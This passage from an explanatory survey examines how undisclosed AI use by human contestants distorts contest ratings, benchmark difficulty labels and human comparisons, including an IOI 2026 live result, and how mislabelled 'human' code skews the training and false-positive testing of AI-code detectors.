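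Now 50 of the contestants start using a stronger model and always finish ahead of the tested model. About 95 of the 950 honest contestants still beat it, so 145 contestants finish ahead of it. If everyone's recorded rating is still 1500, the tested model's rating drops to 1808. Suppose that after more contests, the AI users have gained 500 points each and the honest contestants have lost about 26 each. The tested model's rating is then 1829, which is still too low.

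The error reverses if the 50 AI users later enter a contest without AI help, perhaps because it is proctored. They then perform like everyone else but still have ratings of 2000. Only 100 people finish ahead of the tested model, and beating so many highly rated contestants raises its rating to 1916.

| Situation | Entrants ahead of the model | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 100 | 1882 |
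| 50 use AI, ratings not yet updated | 145 | 1808 |
| 50 use AI, ratings updated | 145 | 1829 |
| The same 50 compete without AI | 100 | 1916 |

The tested model has the same ability in every row. The amounts would differ in practice because real contestants vary in skill and rating systems don't conserve points exactly. Whether AI use lowers or raises the model's rating depends on who uses AI, when they use it, and whether ratings have adjusted to it.

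Percentiles can also be wrong in either direction. With 145 entrants ahead of it, the tested model appears to be better than 85.5% of humans, though it still beats 90% of those who worked alone. If 200 extra accounts had instead entered with answers from a weak model and all finished behind the tested model, it would have beaten 1,100 of 1,200 entrants, or 91.7%. Reporting that as "better than 91.7% of humans" would count those 200 accounts as humans, although they submitted a weaker model's answers.

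If only 1.8% of entrants used AI, matching the sanction rate in Codeforces' Division 2, the 90% in this example would fall to about 88.4%. The sanction rate leaves out AI users who weren't caught, so the real effect could be much larger. Even a few AI users make a big difference near the top. A model that would finish in the top 0.1% of honest contestants drops to about the top 1.1% if 1% of entrants use a stronger AI, and most of those ahead of it are then AI users.

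### Difficulty labels

Benchmark builders often use human results to decide how hard a problem is. *AetherCode* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked problems from major competitions partly by how many contestants solved them, then divided most of them into easy, medium and hard. It labelled a problem "extreme" if no contestant had solved it, so undetected AI use by one contestant could be enough to remove that label.

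If AI users solve a problem that most people couldn't solve unaided, the problem looks easier than it is. This tends to lower models' scores on problems labelled hard, because the problems that models can solve are the ones most likely to move to an easier category. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 hard problems. If AI users' solutions cause 20 of those 40 to be relabelled as medium, the same model solves only 20 of the remaining 80 hard problems, and its score falls from 40% to 25%.

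The score on medium problems would probably also rise, since the model can solve all 20 problems added to that group. The overall score on the same problems doesn't change. Problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) are largely unaffected by this error, because its contestants compete under supervision and without internet access. Solve rates from open online rounds are less reliable.

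### Fresh problems and private tests

Testing a model on new problems, as LiveCodeBench does, ensures that it has not trained on their published answers, though the problems may still resemble old ones. Comparing the model with humans remains difficult, because the standings from an online contest in 2026 may include people who used AI. Researchers could use human results from before 2021 instead, but those cover only old problems, whose solutions models have probably seen.

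Keeping tests private protects the answers for longer. OpenAI suggests that benchmark builders write original tasks privately, password-protect any datasets they publish, and include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. The string works only if developers search for it and it survives copying, and a machine-written solution in someone else's file probably won't include it.

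A private test is also harder for outsiders to check. Independent reviewers could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because they could read its public tasks. If 30% of a private benchmark's tasks were broken, only its owner could notice. Owners could help by letting outside auditors inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing tasks once new ones replace them. Private tasks can still reach a model's provider during testing, which is a risk for benchmarks such as LBPP.

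### IOI 2026 as a live test

A live contest with supervised contestants deals with both distortions, because its problems are new to everyone and the human results are reliable. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the event, before they became public. The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the contestants, no internet access, and at most 50 submissions per problem. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12.

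The system was built on Nemotron-3-Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters from the chip company NVIDIA. For each problem it worked in five rounds:

1. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote up to 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from one another.
2. It used the resulting scores, which show how many points a program earned on each part of the problem, to guide the next round.
3. In the last round it wrote up to 1,000 programs, ran them on test inputs that the model had helped create, and submitted the ten that ranked highest.

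The model's training data could not have contained solutions to these problems. The model had trained on many older contest problems, some of which may have used similar methods. But human contestants also prepare by solving old problems, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair in the way a leaked answer would.

The resources were far from equal, however. The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors and could write up to 1,800 programs per problem. The version of the model used in the live run earned 52.8% of the points on the previous year's problems when limited to one program per problem. Much of the system's strength therefore came from writing many programs and learning from the judge's feedback. The result measures the whole system's performance within the contest's limits on time and submissions.

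A single run's score also depends partly on luck. After the contest, the team ran a simpler version of the procedure five times. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. The average was above the best human score, but at least one run fell just below it.

Pan and colleagues contrasted GPT-5's simulated sixth place at IOI 2025 with its 5.9% success rate on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, and judged it far below the best humans. A year later, a system outscored every human contestant on new IOI problems. That result and an OpenAI system's win at the 2026 AtCoder finals make it hard to argue that high scores on contest problems come mainly from leaks.

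The live result doesn't rule out inflated scores on older benchmarks. If a model solves 90% of a leaked benchmark and 70% of an equally hard new one, leakage could account for the 20-point difference, but the model can still solve 70% of problems it has never seen. To measure the inflation, researchers need two sets of problems that differ only in whether the answers leaked. The comparisons between SWE-bench versions, and between public and private Kotlin tasks, don't quite meet that condition.

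## What mislabelled human code does to the training and testing of detectors

Leaked answers distort a benchmark score no matter who wrote them, but a detector depends on correct authorship labels. It learns what human code looks like from programs labelled "human", and its developers measure its false positive rate on other programs with the same label. If a model wrote some of these programs, the detector learns to treat some machine-written code as human, and correct flags count as false positives in testing.

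Wrong labels are common enough to matter. AIDev, the collection of pull requests by coding agents, also includes a comparison set of 6,618 pull requests labelled "human" based on the accounts that submitted them. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) found explicit signs of AI use, such as a credit to a named tool or a link to an agent's session, in 334 of these (5.0%). The true share is probably higher, because developers can delete such signs.

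### Why concentrated errors do more harm than random ones

The effect of wrong labels depends on which samples are mislabelled. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sorts theories of label noise by what the chance of an error may depend on. In the simplest theory, every label has the same chance of being wrong. In others, the chance depends on the sample's true class, on the sample itself, or on how close the sample is to the decision boundary, which separates the samples a classifier puts in one class from those it puts in the other.

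Take an invented detector that recognises only three styles of program: terse, tidy and heavily commented. It learns from 1,000 programs labelled human and 1,000 labelled machine-written, and gives each style the label that most of its examples have. Each cell shows the number labelled human, then the number labelled machine-written:

| Training labels | Terse | Tidy | Heavily commented |
|---|---|---|---|
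| All correct | 800 / 100 | 150 / 250 | 50 / 650 |
| A fifth of all labels swapped at random | 660 / 240 | 170 / 230 | 170 / 530 |
| 200 "human" programs are machine-written, in the usual mix of styles | 660 / 100 | 170 / 250 | 170 / 650 |
| 200 "human" programs are machine-written, 180 of them tidy | 650 / 100 | 300 / 250 | 50 / 650 |

In the first three rows, the detector classifies terse code as human and the other two styles as machine-written. Random errors make the majority label in each style less dominant, so the detector needs more examples to learn it, but the classifications stay the same. In the last row, the detector classifies tidy code as human. It therefore catches 65% of the correctly labelled machine-written programs instead of 90%, and 5% of programs like the 200 mislabelled ones instead of 95%.

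Errors in a real archive probably resemble the last row more than the second. They affect only machine-written code, and probably not all of it equally. Stewards remove the most obvious cases, and dataset builders often strip comments. Contestants may also use different models and instructions than the researchers do when they generate the machine-written half of a training set.

Code that a model has only revised is especially likely to fall near the boundary between human and machine code. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, had six models solve Codeforces problems both from the problem statement alone and by revising an accepted human solution. For Python, the cosine similarity between the human solution and the model's was 0.21 to 0.27 when the model worked from the statement alone, and 0.50 to 0.85 when it revised the human solution.

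Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Archive errors depend on the true label, so the result in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) does not cover them. The paper proves that when errors depend on the sample but not on its true label, a method that learns the best classifier for the noisy labels also learns the best one for the correct labels. This holds as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong, because errors can then shrink a majority but not reverse it.

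Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, studied the harder case, where the chance of a wrong label depends on both the example and its true label. They proved that even the best method can be left with an excess error proportional to the average noise rate. They concluded that learning from noisy samples requires either some clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. This is a worst-case result, so a particular archive may do less damage, but its size alone doesn't guarantee that.

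### How wrong labels change a test result

Suppose a share e of a "human" test set is machine-written. The detector flags the real human code at its false positive rate (FPR) and the rest at its true positive rate (TPR), so the false positive rate that its developers measure is

measured FPR = FPR × (1 − e) + TPR × e

Suppose a test set has 1,000 programs labelled human, but 200 of them are machine-written. A detector that flags 2% of human programs and 90% of machine-written ones will flag 16 of the 800 human programs and 180 of the 200 machine-written ones. Because all 196 are labelled human, the developers count them as false positives and report a false positive rate of 19.6%, nearly ten times the true rate of 2%.

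The better a detector is at finding machine-written code, the more it loses in such a test. The second detector below has four times the FPR of the first and misses most machine-written code:

| Machine-written share of the "human" test set | FPR 0.02, TPR 0.90 | FPR 0.08, TPR 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 14.4% |

Once the share passes about 11%, the worse detector has the lower measured rate.

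*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) deals with the same situation in general form: researchers have reliable examples of one class, but only an unlabelled mixture in place of the other. If they know e, they can recover the real rate:

FPR = (measured FPR − TPR × e) / (1 − e)

They can correct AUC in a similar way. A mislabelled machine-written program should outrank a correctly labelled one about half the time, so

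measured AUC = AUC × (1 − e) + e/2

An AUC of 0.98 therefore falls to 0.884 when e is 0.20. Both formulas assume that the mislabelled programs resemble the machine-written ones in the rest of the test. They also need an accurate value for e, which is usually unknown. If the developers in the example guessed 15% instead of 20%, they would calculate an FPR of 7.2% instead of 2%.

A detector trained on the same wrong labels can avoid this penalty. Suppose researchers test two versions of the three-style detector on 1,000 machine-written programs and 1,000 "human" ones with the errors in the last row of the first table. The version trained on correct labels flags 350 of the "human" programs and is 77.5% accurate. The version trained on the wrong labels flags only 50 and is 80% accurate. With correct test labels, the first would score 85% and the second would still score 80%.

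Researchers often split one dataset at random into training and test parts, which then share the same kinds of labelling errors. A near-perfect score on such a split is not evidence that the labels are right.

### Old code teaches a detector the date

Human code from before 2021 avoids nearly all of these errors, but it can become outdated. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (Ardito, 2023) describes this problem for detectors of AI-written essays. Recent text is no longer a reliable human sample, but language changes, so a detector trained only on old human text may flag recent human text as AI-written because it differs from the training text.

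Code contains many clues to its date, including libraries, language versions and common idioms. For example, Python gained its `match` statement in October 2021. If all the human examples are older than that, only machine-written examples can contain the statement, and the detector may learn that `match` indicates a model. Testing on old human code would not reveal this mistake, which would appear only when the detector flagged newer human code that uses `match`.

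Mixing sources can produce both problems in one dataset. For CoDet-M4, Orel and colleagues used CodeSearchNet because its 2019 release predates the widespread use of AI for coding. CodeSearchNet has no C++, so they collected most of their 15,568 human C++ samples from GitHub through its API. They give no cut-off date for these or for their 103,792 human solutions from Codeforces.

A probability-based detector may make the opposite error and pass machine-written code as human. An updated version of *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) tested methods for determining whether a model trained on a given piece of code. It compared the same 600 functions from the training data first with 600 other functions from late 2025, then with 600 from January to July 2026. Both the performance and the ranking of the methods changed. A model may assign newer code a lower probability simply because it is new, and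 a detector that treats low probability as a sign of human authorship would then be too lenient with that code.

Some evidence suggests that detectors can handle human code slightly newer than their training examples. Daniotti and colleagues used human examples mostly from 2018, and their corrected estimate of the machine-written share of code in the United States in 2020 was 0%. Two years of change had therefore not noticeably raised the false positive rate. The same check is impossible for 2024 because nobody knows which of that year's functions people wrote.

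*From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports a test of a detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022. Its developers had set the detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. It flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files, depending on how it combined its scores. When it judged single lines, it flagged 17.33%.

Files in an old repository can be recent, but the low rate of flagged files limits how many can be machine-written. If the detector catches 90% of machine-written files, such files make up at most 0.9% of the sample. The test is good evidence that the detector works on real projects as well as on the paired samples from its development. It doesn't show how often the detector would flag code written by a person in 2026.

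### Whether people now write more like models

If programmers pick up habits from the models they use, detectors could produce more false positives even with perfect labels. Two studies have found changes in style consistent with this possibility. In one, Xu and colleagues examined about a million files from 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers. Between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of Python function names in snake_case, which joins lower-case words with underscores, rose from 40.7% to 49.8%. The models they tested also tended to use snake_case, but some of the trends they found began before coding models were common.

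Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured 27 features of names in six programming languages. On average, Python repositories created in the third quarter of 2025 differed from one another in these features 19.7% less than those created in early 2023 did. Naming in other languages also became more uniform, at different times and by different amounts. The dates are approximate because the researchers analysed the latest version of each repository, not the version from the quarter it was created.

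Repositories whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool used longer names, averaging 16.0 characters for Python functions against 13.7 in other repositories. They also followed each language's usual conventions more closely. If that reflects how models write, detectors may be most likely to flag people who follow the conventions carefully. Tamura and Tsugawa claim only that naming is becoming less varied, not that it is converging on the models' style.

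Neither study shows that people have changed how they write. Machine-written code in the repositories could produce the same trends even if people kept their old habits. Suppose 80% of function names in machine-written Python are in snake_case, and the human share has stayed at 40.7%. The overall share would reach 49.8% if models had written 23% of the code. That 23% is not far from Daniotti and colleagues' estimate for US developers in 2024, although they counted a different set of functions. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need recent code that they know people wrote without a model's help.

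### When a detector certifies its own training data

A developer who needs recent human code might filter new files with an existing detector and train the next version on what remains. Ardito warned that retraining a detector on text it has labelled as human could amplify its biases and errors.

Suppose the three-style detector trained on wrong labels screens 1,000 new programs. People wrote 700 of them, in the usual mix of styles, and models wrote 300, of which 270 are tidy. The detector removes the 50 heavily commented programs, including 35 written by people. Of the 950 it passes as human-written, 285 are machine-written. The machine-written share is therefore still 30%, though these programs now appear to have passed a check.

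The version trained on correct labels does better, but it also distorts the next training set. It keeps only the 575 terse programs, of which just 15 are machine-written, and discards every tidy or heavily commented human program. A detector trained on the result would have no human examples of either style.

Testing a detector on human code that it has already filtered is even worse. The filtering removed every sample the detector would flag, so its measured false positive rate is zero, whatever its true rate is.

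A classifier trained on the original AIDev labels flagged 693 of the pull requests labelled human, or 10.5%, as more likely an agent's work than a person's. Ghaleb calls this test circular, because the classifier was trained on the same labels it was used to check, and treats the figure as an upper bound on the mislabelled share.

Ghaleb removed the explicit signs of AI use before training, but the flags were still somewhat informative, since 18.8% of the flagged pull requests had originally contained such a sign, compared with 5.0% of the whole set. The real share of AI-written pull requests could be above or below the 10.5% that were flagged. The same figures imply that the classifier flagged only about 130 of the 334 pull requests that disclosed AI use, and adding the other 204 would raise the share to 13.6%. However, some of those 204 may have involved only slight help from a model, and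 some of the flags are surely wrong.

### Writing under supervision and recording the edits

Supervised sessions can produce recent code with reliable labels. On-site contests and exams already work this way, and researchers could pay programmers to write other kinds of code without AI. The supervised time required limits the size of a collection. If each program takes half an hour, 1,000 programs require 500 hours. A thousand programs are enough to roughly measure a false positive rate near 1%, but the larger training sets contain hundreds of thousands of samples.

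Code written under supervision can also be unrepresentative. Contest solutions are short, and detectors trained on them do badly on other code. Professional programmers who normally work with an AI tool may write differently without it. Supervised code is therefore better suited to testing detectors than to training them.

A recorded editing history is easier to collect, because people can work as usual while their editor saves each change. Ardito describes a student who was falsely accused in April 2023 of using AI and cleared her name with the drafts that Google Docs had saved automatically. For code, the record would have to be more detailed than an ordinary Git history, where a single commit can add a finished file.

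Even a record of every keystroke shows only how text got into the editor. Someone can copy a chatbot's answer by hand from another screen, and software can imitate typing. The recordings also capture deleted passwords and private notes, so many programmers would refuse to share them. Recording new work can't show how the code already in archives was written. The human code in CoDet-M4 and Droid came from existing collections of finished programs, not from supervised sessions or recorded edits.

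### Watermarks and providers' records

Companies that run models could help by watermarking their output. Ardito gives a simple example in which the dictionary is divided into two sets and the model alternates between them. A person is very unlikely to write a long text that follows this pattern, but paraphrasing can destroy the pattern. Code is harder to watermark than prose because its syntax leaves fewer choices, and renaming the variables can remove some of the marks.

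Some agents already mark their code by adding a credit to their commits. Ghaleb tested how much these credits and other explicit signs help to identify the agent behind a pull request. With all of them removed, the F1 for Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45, while for Codex it hardly changed, from 0.99 to 0.98. Most of the remaining evidence was in the commit messages and the pull request descriptions, and contest archives have no such descriptions. When Ghaleb's classifier separated agents' pull requests from human ones, it scored 0.85 from the title and description alone, but only 0.65 from the code.

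A provider could also keep a signed fingerprint of every program its models write, so dataset builders could check whether a file matches one. This would raise privacy concerns, and a simple fingerprint would miss edited copies. Models that people run on their own computers would leave no record with any provider.

Even good provider records would leave some machine-written code labelled as human. If 20% of a "human" collection is machine-written and a dataset builder uses the records to find and remove four fifths of that code, 4.8% of the remaining programs are still mislabelled.

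### Working with imperfect labels

Noise-aware training is meant to limit the influence of wrong labels. Droid tried it on code by dropping the most uncertain "human" samples, but this raised its detectors' scores only slightly. The theory suggests combining a large noisy training set with a small clean one. If the errors are spread evenly over machine-written code, the detector still ranks programs in the right order, and the clean samples are needed only to set the threshold. But errors concentrated in one style make the ranking wrong, which changing the threshold can't fix.

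Estimating only the machine-written share, as Daniotti and colleagues did on GitHub, avoids judging individual files. But their correction needs a false positive rate measured on human code, so wrong labels affect it too. If the real prevalence is p, and a share e of the "human" reference set is machine-written, the formula gives

estimated prevalence = (p − e) / (1 − e)

If the detector catches machine-written code equally well everywhere, its error rates cancel out of the prevalence estimate. When 30% of the archive and 20% of the reference set labelled human are machine-written, the estimate is 12.5%, however good the detector is. If the two shares are equal, the estimate is zero.
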